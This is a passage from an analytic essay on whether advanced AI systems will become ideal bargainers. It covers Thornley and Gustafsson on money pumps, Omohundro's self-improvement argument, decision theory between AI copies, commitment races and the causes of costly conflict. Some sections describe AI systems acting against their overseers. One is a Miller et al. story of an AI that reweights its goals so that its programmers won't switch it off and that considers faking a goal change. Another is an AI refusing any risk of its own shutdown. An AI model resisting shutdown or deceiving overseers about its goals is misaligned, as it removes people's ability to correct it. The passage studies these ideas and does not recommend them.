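Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent gives up P for a later choice between Q and R, and the rule then forbids Q because Q is worse than P. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred Q to R. But then both would be worse than P, and an agent that foresaw the choice would never have given up P.

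Gustafsson would reject this response because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. An agent that holds the licence and can have 99 for it faces the same two options whether or not someone once offered it 100, so taking 99 is reasonable in both cases or in neither. On this view, the agent can make a series of individually reasonable choices that add up to a sure loss, and Gustafsson concludes that its preferences must be at fault.

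Thornley answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction. A developer can give an agent a memory and a rule for using it, whatever philosophers think of the rule. I think this reply succeeds against the prediction, since the rule is simple and protects the agent without changing its preferences.

Readers of Thornley's post raised a better objection, that an agent following this rule will come to look as if its preferences were complete. In the patent case, suppose the agent holds the licence and turns down 110. It must then refuse anything less. If it later turns down 140, its minimum rises to 140. Someone who meets the agent after many such offers will find that it has a fairly definite price.

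This helps the convergence argument less than it seems to. The price depends on which offers the agent happened to refuse, so nobody could have calculated it from the agent's original preferences. The other side also has a reason to bargain differently, because a generous offer that fails permanently raises this agent's price, whereas it would do no lasting harm with an ideal bargainer whose preferences are known.

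Another reader challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem stupid. Others suggested a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that copies the gaps in human values, and one that developers have trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. A further objection was that memory takes resources, and that a sheep can't escape a wolf by declining to be eaten. That is true, but having complete preferences wouldn't make the sheep any safer.

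Thornley's argument does not undermine all of the first premise. He points out that Gustafsson's defences of Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness, but Gustafsson's case against circular preferences does not. The agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X can also avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan of refusing every offer, but it must then turn down Z at the last step when it would rather have Z than X. The agent with a gap never has to go against a preference. So there is much more reason to expect capable agents to lose their circular preferences than to fill their gaps.

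### Keeping to a plan

An agent can also violate Independence safely by taking its past into account. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) relies on the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and always chooses by looking only at what is still possible. An agent can give up the second habit and still carry out its plans, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. In Yudkowsky's switch example, a resolute agent pays one cent to set the switch to the $5 million gamble and leaves it there when the coin lands tails, even though it would take the sure $1 million if it were choosing afresh.

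Contrary to the post's claim, Gustafsson's work shows that an agent can't do just as well by predicting its own later choices and planning around them. Suppose the switch starts at the $5 million gamble. The trader offers to lock it there for a cent, and says that otherwise the agent will be able to move it for free after the flip. The agent knows that it would then move the switch to the sure million, which, by its present preferences, would turn the whole arrangement into the worse gamble. It could keep the gamble for free by refusing both offers, but only if it stuck to its plan, so it pays the cent.

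An agent of this kind would be hard to model with standard bargaining theory. Rubinstein's model includes only threats that a party would still want to carry out when the time came, but a resolute agent may carry out a threat because it planned to, even when it would then do better not to. It avoids sure losses as well as an ideal bargainer does, but the calculation that gave A 60.5 no longer applies to it.

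Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump, and Gustafsson found only something close to one. His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second candy bar. This person will pay a fixed amount to remove any risk of death, however small, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss. An AI system might regard its own permanent shutdown the same way. No ordinary utility number would then represent how bad a fight was for it, so Nash's formula couldn't be applied.

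### Whether training removes exploitable preferences

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. One of his examples is a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular, though each member's are consistent. Many companies run their boards this way despite fierce competition. Presumably, either hardly anyone exploits these circular preferences or the advantages of majority voting outweigh the losses.

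To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. People mostly take advantage of each other by force, by fraud, or by knowing more about the market, and satisfying every axiom doesn't protect an agent from these. Bales argues that developers may therefore get more from making an AI system better at finance than from removing the last inconsistencies in its preferences. Removing them all may also take an impossible amount of computation.

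The best reply is that inconsistency can harm an agent even if nobody exploits it. Yudkowsky noted that the penny in his examples can stand for wasted time. An agent that spends an hour changing a program from one design to another and back has wasted that hour, and training that rewards finished work will penalise it. This pressure is real, and Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that training will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that come up often and where exploitation is a serious risk. That gives much less reason to expect consistent choices in a violent confrontation, which may never have come up in training.

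### What coherence leaves open in a bargain

Yudkowsky said explicitly that coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value, or how much weight it should give others' happiness. This matters in bargaining because the amounts a theorist writes down as payoffs may not be the agent's utilities.

Suppose that in the running example B also cares about A, and counts each unit that A gets as worth half a unit to itself. A fight, which is worth 50 to A, is now worth 30 + 25 = 55 to B, and a split that gives A an amount x is worth 100 − x/2. B prefers any split that leaves A less than 90 to a fight, where before the limit was 70. The Nash solution now gives A 70 instead of 60, and B 30. B is as coherent as it was before, but it ends up with 10 less of the prize because it cares about its opponent. (Spite moves the limit the other way.)

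The Nash bargaining solution also depends on the agents' attitudes to risk. *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes a utility function that only ranks sure outcomes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, which also determines what gambles an agent will accept. Suppose two agents divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both prefer more to less, so they rank sure amounts in the same way. If both have utility equal to the amount they receive, the Nash solution is 50 each. If one is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the amount, it gets only about 33. A theorist who knew only how each agent ranked the possible divisions could not tell these cases apart.

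The same problem affects experiments. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player who wants only points for itself should defect whatever the other does. But a player who wants the highest total should cooperate, because that makes the total 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. So when a language model cooperates, researchers need evidence from outside the game to tell whether it is reasoning badly about its own points or reasoning well about a different goal.

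## Whether reflection and self-improvement lead to the ideal

Training may leave AI systems with some inconsistent preferences, as Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, but the systems might remove these themselves. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system that can redesign itself will find that its inconsistencies hinder its goals, whatever those are, and will rewrite itself as a rational economic agent.

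### Omohundro's argument

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever a system's goals are, it needs resources such as time, energy and materials to reach them.
2. Inconsistent choices waste resources, as when an agent pays to trade in a circle.
3. A system that can inspect its own design will notice the waste.
4. It will compare its design with possible replacements and switch to whichever serves its goals best.
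5. A rational agent does better than an irrational one in almost any situation, so the system will end up as a rational agent with a single utility function. It will then protect that function from further changes.

To compare designs, though, the system needs a standard, and the argument assumes that it already has a single utility function to judge by. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no such function. It can see that trading round the circle costs it 3 and gains it nothing, and that reversing any one of the three preferences would stop the loss. One reversal makes X its favourite, another Y, and the third Z. All three save the same amount of money, and the agent can't use its original preferences to choose among them, because those preferences are circular.

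Omohundro gives a good reason to expect a self-improving agent to stop wasting resources, but no way to predict which consistent preferences it will end up with. Suppose B would accept 35 when a deal is described one way and refuse it when the same deal is described another way. After reflection, B might always accept 35 or always refuse it. Both are consistent, and A needs to know which B will do before it can work out what to offer.

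Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals also assumes that the agent already has consistent goals. Miller and colleagues illustrate the argument with an AI that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It judges both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, so it keeps the old one. An agent with several half-formed, conflicting goals has no such test.

The system must also know what its goals are and what a redesigned version of itself would do. A learned agent's preferences are implicit in an enormous number of parameters, and the agent may be no better at reading them than its developers are. It can't hold a complete model of the world either, since that model would have to include the agent itself. And it can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do.

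Some agents would lose by becoming rational. Miller and colleagues note that an agent may not benefit from rationality if its goal is partly to be irrational, or if others would treat it worse for being rational. The second case comes up in bargaining. When A knows that B never accepts less than 45, B gets 45. If B replaces this rule with careful calculation and lets A see the change, the Nash solution gives B only 40.

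### What reflection leaves alone

Researchers call a trait reflectively stable if an agent that has it finds, on reflection, no reason to change it. Abram Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, says that such properties "tile" because they repeat from one moment of the agent's existence to the next. Agents can differ in several traits that matter in bargaining and still each be reflectively stable. The convergence argument would be much stronger if only ideal bargainers were reflectively stable, or if all reflectively stable agents bargained alike.

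Beliefs are an example. A demanded 90 earlier because it gave a 60 per cent chance to B having the higher cost of fighting, so it expected 74 from that demand instead of a safe 70. Another agent in A's position, which started from different assumptions, might put the chance at 40 per cent on the same evidence. It would then expect only 66 from demanding 90, so it would demand 70. However carefully these two agents examine their beliefs, each will calculate that adopting the other's would lower its expected payoff by 4.

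Enough shared evidence would usually lead two powerful AI systems to the same beliefs, provided that neither had given the truth a probability of zero to begin with. But they could still disagree in their first serious confrontation, because they will have few earlier cases to learn from. This problem wouldn't arise if agents with the same information always had the same beliefs, as Harsanyi claimed, but reflection alone doesn't make that true.

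An agent's attitude to risk is also stable, at least when it acts alone. A risk-averse agent won't want to become risk-neutral, because it would then take gambles that it now dislikes. In a negotiation, though, it may have a reason to change. The risk-averse agent that got only about 33 of 100 under the Nash solution would get 50 if it could hand the negotiation to a risk-neutral successor and its opponent could see that it had done so.

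Agents can also keep different standards of fairness however long they reflect. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100. A thinks a fair deal gives both sides the same gain over fighting, while B thinks it gives each side half the prize, and each would rather fight than accept less than it considers fair. A demands 60 and B demands 50, so they fight. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni warns that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split what they are negotiating over.

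### A dilemma between two copies

Agents with the same beliefs and goals can still use different decision theories. The simplest illustration is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one AI system. In the version used in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), each copy decides, without communicating, whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Each ends up with 1 point if both do so and 0 if neither does.

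Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges a choice only by what it causes. One copy's choice has no causal effect on the other's, so a CDT agent would lose 1 by paying, whatever the other does, and it refuses. Two CDT agents therefore get 0 each.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats its choice as evidence about everything connected with it. If one copy pays, the other probably does too, because they think alike. Paying costs 1 and the other copy's payment is worth 2, so an EDT agent pays if doing so raises the probability that the other copy pays by more than 50 percentage points.

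That is a demanding condition. Suppose the agent doesn't know how often it pays in such games and considers every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Then its copy's chance of paying is two-thirds if the agent pays and one-third if it refuses. The difference is only a third, so the agent refuses. An agent that has tested itself thousands of times and knows exactly how often it pays learns nothing more from its own choice, so it also refuses. Self-examination could therefore turn a cooperative evidential agent into one that defects against its copies.

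Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its particular situation. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two copies gets the chance to pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying gives each copy a half chance of gaining 2 points and a half chance of losing 1, for an expected gain of 0.5 points. After the toss, the chosen copy can only lose by paying, since the other has no decision to make. Causal and evidential agents therefore refuse, but an updateless agent pays because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

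### Why a causal agent need not become an evidential one

Causal agents do badly against their copies, so one might expect them to notice and switch to another decision theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) worked out what a causal agent would do if it could rewrite itself. In their example, the agent can rewrite itself, then someone copies it, then each copy can rewrite itself, and finally the copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

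At the first opportunity, the agent rewrites itself because it sees that this will cause both future copies to cooperate. CDT is therefore not reflectively stable. But if the agent misses that opportunity, neither copy will rewrite itself at the second. Each copy considers the other's decision causally independent of its own, so it expects only to lose by becoming cooperative.

The rewritten agent, called "son of CDT", follows whatever plan looked best by causal reasoning at the time of the rewrite. If the rewrite happened on Monday, the agent will cooperate with a copy of it made on Tuesday, but not with one made on Sunday. An evidential agent would cooperate with both if it were confident enough that they were similar to it. Two AI systems that different companies had built from the same published model would be like the Sunday copies, because they separated before either could rewrite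 itself.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmailer who obtained the agent's source code before the agent rewrote itself, and who makes a threat only after predicting from that code that the agent will pay. A causal agent treats the prediction as something it can no longer affect, so it has no reason to turn itself into an agent that refuses, and it remains open to blackmail.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts against CDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) think it does, because a theory that advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time as rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, defends paying a blackmailer when exposure would be worse.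 On his view, someone known never to pay might not have been threatened, but that doesn't make refusing the better choice once the threat has been made.

DiGiovanni's agenda, citing Cooper and co-authors, states that AIs' attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting". The example of the copies shows how this can happen. Suppose a causal agent watches pairs of evidential agents earn 1 point each while it and its own copy earn 0. The causal agent understood the rules of the game, so its lower score doesn't reveal a mistake about them. By its calculation, each evidential agent would have earned 2 by refusing, so it concludes that the others were lucky in their opponents. An evidential agent watching the same games agrees with the causal agent on every observable fact, but disagrees about how to act on those facts and concludes that causal agents reason badly.

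*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a possible way around this, in which a causal agent thinks it might be a simulation. Suppose the other copy will decide by simulating the agent and doing whatever the simulation does. If the agent is the simulation, paying causes the other copy to pay, which is worth 2 to the real agent. If the agent is the real one, paying costs it 1. At even odds, and if the simulation cares about the real agent's score, paying is worth 0.5 on average, so a causal agent pays. But it pays only if it thinks it is likely enough to be a simulation. This turns the disagreement about decision theory into one about beliefs, which reflection may not resolve either.

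An agent could judge decision theories by weighing the philosophical arguments, as people do, rather than by the theory it already has, and switch if an argument convinced it. This is the best hope for convergence on a decision theory, but it depends on the agent being disposed to follow such arguments, and different agents could still find different arguments convincing.

AI systems may also acquire a decision theory from training, but training needn't select the one that gives them the best results. Suppose two copies of a model can each pay 1 unit to give the other 2, and the model pays 90 per cent of the time. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they score better than average. Against a typical copy, paying earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and refusing earns 1.8. Training therefore favours refusing until the copies almost never pay and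 each earns almost nothing. Comparing the two scores this way treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed, as a causal agent does.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, in settings like this, certain reinforcement learners can settle only on behaviour characteristic of causal decision theory. Developers could counter this tendency by rewarding copies for their joint score, and they have a commercial reason to do so if they want their agents to work together. A model's decision theory may therefore depend on how its developers assign rewards.

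### Changing goals to get a better deal

Omohundro allowed for exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. For example, to deter an attack, an agent might change its utility function so that it wants revenge even when taking revenge would harm it, and reveal the change to its opponent.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent will want new goals if it expects to do better with them by the standard of its old ones. This will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. New goals can then help, even though the agent could act the same way while keeping its old ones, because others sometimes respond to the change itself. In their example, a villain threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change what you want, and pretending won't help because the villain has a brain scanner.

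They illustrate the argument with a story about an AI that at first cares only about paperclips. Its programmers consider switching it off, so it gives their wishes the same weight as paperclips. Later it gives weight to the rest of humanity, so that other people won't switch it off. It also gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know.

How much an AI changes its goals to influence other agents depends on the competition. An AI with no serious rivals has no reason to make such changes. One that faces a few powerful agents will probably make some. Miller and colleagues think that if many AIs are equally powerful and falling slightly behind could be fatal, the AIs might give up almost all of their original goals and end up with goals nearly identical to each other's, chosen for their effect on other agents.

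Agents would then converge on a different end point from the one the argument needs, because they would choose their preferences strategically, whereas standard models take preferences as given. The resulting agents may also be worse at avoiding conflict. An AI whose preferences rule out yielding to blackmail will end up in a fight if it meets a blackmailer that has already bound itself to carry out its threat.

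All of this requires that others can verify the change. The AI in the story considers pretending to change its goals, and decides against it only because its programmers would probably notice. It later worries that its past self may have hidden a mechanism that would restore the old goals. As long as outsiders can't reliably read an AI's goals, the AI gains little more from a real change than from a convincing pretence, and Omohundro's case for protecting goals remains strong.

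### Whether there is time

Agents that would eventually become good bargainers by reflecting might fight before they had finished. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warned that the ability to start a destructive conflict could come before the ability to redesign oneself or inspect others, though they did not forecast that it would. Attacking may take only enough skill to do damage, while a safe settlement may require each side to understand and verify how the other makes decisions. The convergence argument works only if the reflective abilities arrive first, and Omohundro's reasoning does not show that they will.

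They also point out that competition may keep agents from using these abilities even if they have them. A rival could get ahead while an agent designs a more transparent successor. Suppose A's redesign would rule out a fight but lower its chance of winning one from 0.6 to 0.5. Fighting would then be worth 40 to each side, and the Nash solution would give A 50. Without the redesign, A would get 60 if the talks succeed and 50 if they end in a fight. So A does better to skip the redesign unless the talks are certain to fail. Both sides might gain if they slowed down together, but they would have to agree to do so, and they may not yet be able to trust each other to keep the agreement.

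Safe Pareto improvements would let AIs reduce the damage from failed bargaining without first agreeing on what is fair. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on, because general progress in AI may not carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material. This evidence is anecdotal and could soon be out of date. A more lasting difficulty is that nobody can quickly check answers to such conceptual questions, which also makes it harder to train models to answer them well.

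Humans could also close off the option by accident. Some safe Pareto improvements work by giving an AI a surrogate goal, a new goal that others can threaten instead of its original goals. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a precaution, forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, however well it understood the reasons for doing so.

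An agent that foresees these problems will plausibly put off binding decisions until it has thought them through, provided that waiting does little harm and nobody can gain by moving first. But in what researchers call a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before the other does, so each has a reason not to wait.

Suppose A can commit to demanding 65 and B can commit to demanding 45, and neither will know until tomorrow whether the other has done so. If only one of them commits, the other gives way. If both commit, they fight, and if both wait, they agree on 60 and 40. When A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will commit, committing is worth 60.5 to A and waiting is worth 58.5. A therefore commits, even though it knows this could lead to a fight. Waiting is better only if A thinks B is more likely than not to commit.

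Whether A waits can again depend on its decision theory. If A and B are near-copies and A uses evidential decision theory, A's own decision to wait is strong evidence that B will wait too. A then expects about 60 from waiting and about 50 from committing, so it waits. If A had the same foresight but used causal decision theory, it might not wait.

Conditional commitments are of limited help. A could commit to demanding 65 but promise to back down if it found that B had made an incompatible commitment. B could exploit this promise by committing to a high demand. DiGiovanni notes that an AI that expected such exploitation might make its commitment unconditional.

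Better inspection has mixed effects. Clifton's 2020 agenda uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains only if the other driver sees it. Closer monitoring makes it less likely that both drivers will throw out their wheels at the same moment, but it also gives each driver more reason to do so first.

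Early AIs may not need a complete theory of bargaining to avoid the worst outcomes. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni hope to get them into a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", where they reason well enough at the start to avoid catastrophic commitments and can correct their remaining mistakes later. But if the starting point matters, two equally capable AIs could reflect for the same time and still bargain differently because they began with different habits of thought.

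## What the theory predicts when both bargainers are fully rational

Even if training and reflection produce ideal bargainers, the convergence argument also depends on bargaining theory predicting what happens when two such agents meet. The theory does this for some disputes, but in others an immediate deal, a wasteful deal and a fight are all consistent with perfect rationality.

### Six ways for rational agents to lose out together

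Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni listed the possible causes of costly conflict in 2022, building on Fearon's explanations of war. They count an outcome as costly conflict if every agent involved prefers some other outcome. Their list has six causes, some of which they consider unlikely in practice, and they argue informally that it is complete for expected utility maximisers.

| Cause | How rational agents get stuck | What better disclosure and commitment do |
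|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side gambles that the other is weak | Remove it, if each side can prove the facts safely |
| No credible commitment | Each side would break a promise of peace | Remove it, if promises can depend on each other |
| Indivisible prize and no lottery | No available division satisfies both | Remove it, if a lottery is possible and its result binds |
| A bad equilibrium | Each side correctly expects the other to play badly | Make better equilibria available, but don't select one |
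| Miscoordination | Each side wrongly expects the other to give way | Don't remove it |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | One side suspects that the other attacks cooperators | Don't remove it |

Fearon assumed that the parties would find an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed, so his account excludes miscoordination. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni include it because they don't assume equilibrium.

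The list also excludes fights that don't leave one of the agents worse off. Apart from spite, the main example is a fight with an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. Two unforgiving agents with different favourites will behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit to anything.

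### Promises that depend on other promises

When A and B each gain by striking first, better commitment removes the obstacle to peace. If both keep to a split, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If only A attacks, A gets 65 and B gets 15. If only B attacks, A gets 35 and B gets 45. If both attack, the open fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both prefer the split to an open fight.

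A one-sided promise doesn't help here, because if A binds itself to keep the peace, B still prefers 45 to 40 and attacks. But A can make a promise that depends on B's promise. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose A and B both run a program that keeps to the 60–40 split against a copy of itself and attacks anything else. If A switches to another program, B's program attacks and A gets at most 50. So A does not switch, and neither does B.

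Kalai, Kalai and colleagues showed in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that, with conditional commitments, every feasible pair of payoffs in a two-person game is an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure for itself. In the example, A can secure 50 by attacking and B can secure 30. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the open fight. The agents can now reach peace, but they have to choose the same split, because a program that accepts only 60–40 will attack one that accepts only 59–41.

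*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code to make such promises, and that this may be impractical. B also needs a way to know that the code A hands over is the code that will run.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that making commitments only somewhat more credible could make outcomes worse, because agents may threaten each other more often, and the extra threats they carry out could do more harm than the extra treaties prevent. Some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling suggested the same.

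### What secrets cost when nobody makes a mistake

Private information can prevent worthwhile deals even when neither side has a strategic advantage. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in a broad class of cases, no bargaining procedure can ensure that a buyer and a seller make every worthwhile deal when each knows only their own value for the object.

Suppose the seller values the object at c and the buyer values it at v. Each value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other. They should trade whenever v is greater than c, which happens half the time. The gain from a trade is d = v − c, and a gain of size d has density 1 − d. If they made every worthwhile trade, the average gain per meeting would be

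∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64,

which is about 84 per cent of 1/6. The missing deals are the less valuable ones, but there are many of them. In about 44 per cent of the meetings where a deal would benefit both, the buyer and seller part without one.

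In one procedure that does this well, the buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer writes two-thirds of v plus 1/12, and the seller writes two-thirds of c plus 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the buyer writes about 0.48 and the seller about 0.52, so they fail to trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both. The buyer offered less than v and the seller asked for more than c to get better terms on the deals that do go through, which was rational given what each knew.

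A cleverer procedure can't fix this, because people need a reason to be truthful. If a procedure is to make every worthwhile trade, the buyer must receive on average the whole gain from trade, or they will do better by pretending to value the object less. The seller must also receive the whole gain, or they will do better by pretending to value it more. But the trade produces that gain, an average of 1/6 per meeting, only once, so an outsider would have to supply another 1/6. Without this subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail if both sides are free to walk away.

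This doesn't apply to every conflict. In the earlier example, A did not know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30, and its best demand carried a 40 per cent risk of war. But both types of B prefer any share above 30 to fighting, and A prefers any share above 50, so a rule that always gave A 60 and B 40 would prevent every war. War was possible because A could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and chose one that B might reject. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem arises when no single deal is acceptable to every possible type of each bargainer.

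Disclosure solves both problems if agents can prove what they know. If a buyer and seller had each seen proof of the other's value, they would have no reason to miss a worthwhile trade. In the war example, a B with a cost of 10 could prove it, and A would demand 70 instead of 90. A could then infer that a silent B has a cost of 30 and safely demand 90. Nobody would fight, and A would average 82 instead of 74. The B that proves its cost gets only 30, the same as from fighting, but A gains 20 by avoiding the fight and could give B a little of that gain.

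Economists call this unravelling, and it can work with many types of bargainer. The strongest reveal themselves first, then the strongest of those who remain, until anyone who stays silent is assumed to be weak. But a bargainer can weaken its own position by offering proof. Suppose B can prove that its cost of fighting is low only by showing A where its forces are, and this would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9. Fighting would then be worth nothing to B, so B stays silent and the risk of war remains.

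B would disclose if A could first bind itself to use the information only to reach a settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, modelled agents that can make such conditional disclosures. They proved that, under certain conditions, these agents can, without a third-party mediator, reach outcomes that are efficient given all the facts, including those that were initially private. They also described cases in which conditional disclosure allows full cooperation but unconditional disclosure does not. They built programs that approximate equilibria with these efficient outcomes, so that no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by switching programs.

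The agents must be able both to prove private facts and to make binding promises that depend on what the other side promises. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni infer that if agents with both abilities still keep dangerous secrets, conditional disclosure must have been infeasible. But their own list also allows for agents that fail to play an efficient equilibrium even though one is available. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem shows that secrets need not prevent a deal, but it doesn't determine which deal two agents will try to make.

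### Two sensible demands that clash

Two agents can still fail to reach a deal when neither has private information and both can commit perfectly. In a simple version of Nash's demand game, A and B divide 100, and each must demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 60, neither gets anything.

A thinks B will demand 40 with probability 0.7. Demanding 60 then has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 = 42 for A, while demanding 40 guarantees 40, so A demands 60. B has the same belief about A and also demands 60, so both get nothing.

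Each agent misjudged the other's demand, but neither reasoned badly. A can be certain that B is rational and still expect B to demand 40, since that is B's best choice if B expects A to demand 60. B can reason the same way about A. Even if each knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows this, that knowledge gives neither a reason to settle for 40.

Game theorists often exclude such cases by assuming that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, which requires each to be right about the other's strategy. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent demands 60 and the other 40. In the third, each demands 40 with probability two-thirds and 60 with probability one-third, so both demand 60 one time in nine. The assumption makes conflict rarer but doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play.

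Harsanyi's assumption that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs, called a common prior in game theory, also limits how often both agents can end up with nothing. Robert Aumann proved in 1987 that if such agents' rationality is common knowledge, they play as if a mediator had privately recommended a demand to each and each did best by complying. Here the mediator could recommend 60 to both at most one time in five. If it did so more often, at least one agent, on hearing "60", would think it too likely that the other had heard the same, and would demand 40 instead. So even under these strong assumptions, the theory allows any chance from zero to 20 per cent that both get nothing.

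Letting the agents read each other's source code doesn't solve the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

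Each person can submit a program that reads the other's program before choosing a meeting slot. Suppose each thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to stubborn opponents but takes advantage of flexible ones. The best reply is a stubborn program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, so both submit one and the meeting never happens. The programs' ability to read each other perfectly doesn't prevent this, because each person had to choose a program before seeing the other's.

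### The advantage of committing first

If the order of moves is fixed and known, the theory does predict a specific split. Suppose A in the running example can commit to a demand before B acts. A will demand almost 70, and B will accept because fighting is worth only 30 to it. If B commits first, A gets little more than 50. Under Nash's solution, A got 60. The agents, the prize and the odds are the same in all three cases, so we can't calculate the split from a description of the agents alone.

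*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines commitments that an agent can never revoke and that can depend on what other agents commit to. In its example, if Britain committed first, it could use a nuclear threat to extract favours from other countries. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding the equilibria of such games, although there is a fast method for games of perfect information with only two commitments.

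When nobody has fixed who commits first, the result is a commitment race, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named in a 2019 post. He was especially concerned with how the race affects an agent's decision whether to think before committing. If A works out that B has already locked in a demand of 60, A's best reply is to accept 40. But if A had locked in 60 before working this out, and B had foreseen it, B might have given way instead. So A may do better by committing early, after little thought, and by avoiding information about B.

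An ideal bargainer reasons instantly, so nobody can rush it into committing before it has finished thinking. The standard idealisation leaves out much of what worried Kokotajlo. A real agent that takes a second to think may fear that an opponent that takes half a second will commit first, however good both are at reasoning. But instant reasoning doesn't help two agents that finish at the same moment, because they still face the demand game.

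### Two fair rules and one prize

An obvious remedy is for both agents to ask what would be fair, but they may follow different rules of fairness.

In the earlier case, A and B divide 100 or get nothing, and B is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its amount. The Nash solution gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its maximum utility. That fraction is about 61.8 per cent, so A gets 61.8 and B gets 38.2. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, their demands total about 104.9, so there is no deal.

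Expected utility theory doesn't favour either rule. Julian Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They argued that much research on cooperative learning used games with one obviously cooperative outcome, and that methods that produce cooperation in those games can fail when there are several cooperative outcomes and agents rank them differently. They showed such failures in experiments with learning agents.

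As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues developed agents that can switch between norms, and these cooperated much more. But an agent that adapts to whatever norm its opponent prefers is easy to exploit, while one that refuses to adapt will sometimes miss a deal. They concluded that some bargaining failures would remain because of this trade-off.

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents to compromise without rewarding unfair demands. Roughly, each agent lets the other have no more than it thinks the other should fairly get. A would then get the 61.8 that B considers fair for A, and B would get the 33.3 that A considers fair for B. They would lose the remaining 4.9, about a twentieth of the prize, instead of all of it. Neither gains by holding an inflated idea of its own fair share. However, both agents must have adopted the procedure, and Yudkowsky did not prove that each would want to.

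### A floor under failed negotiations

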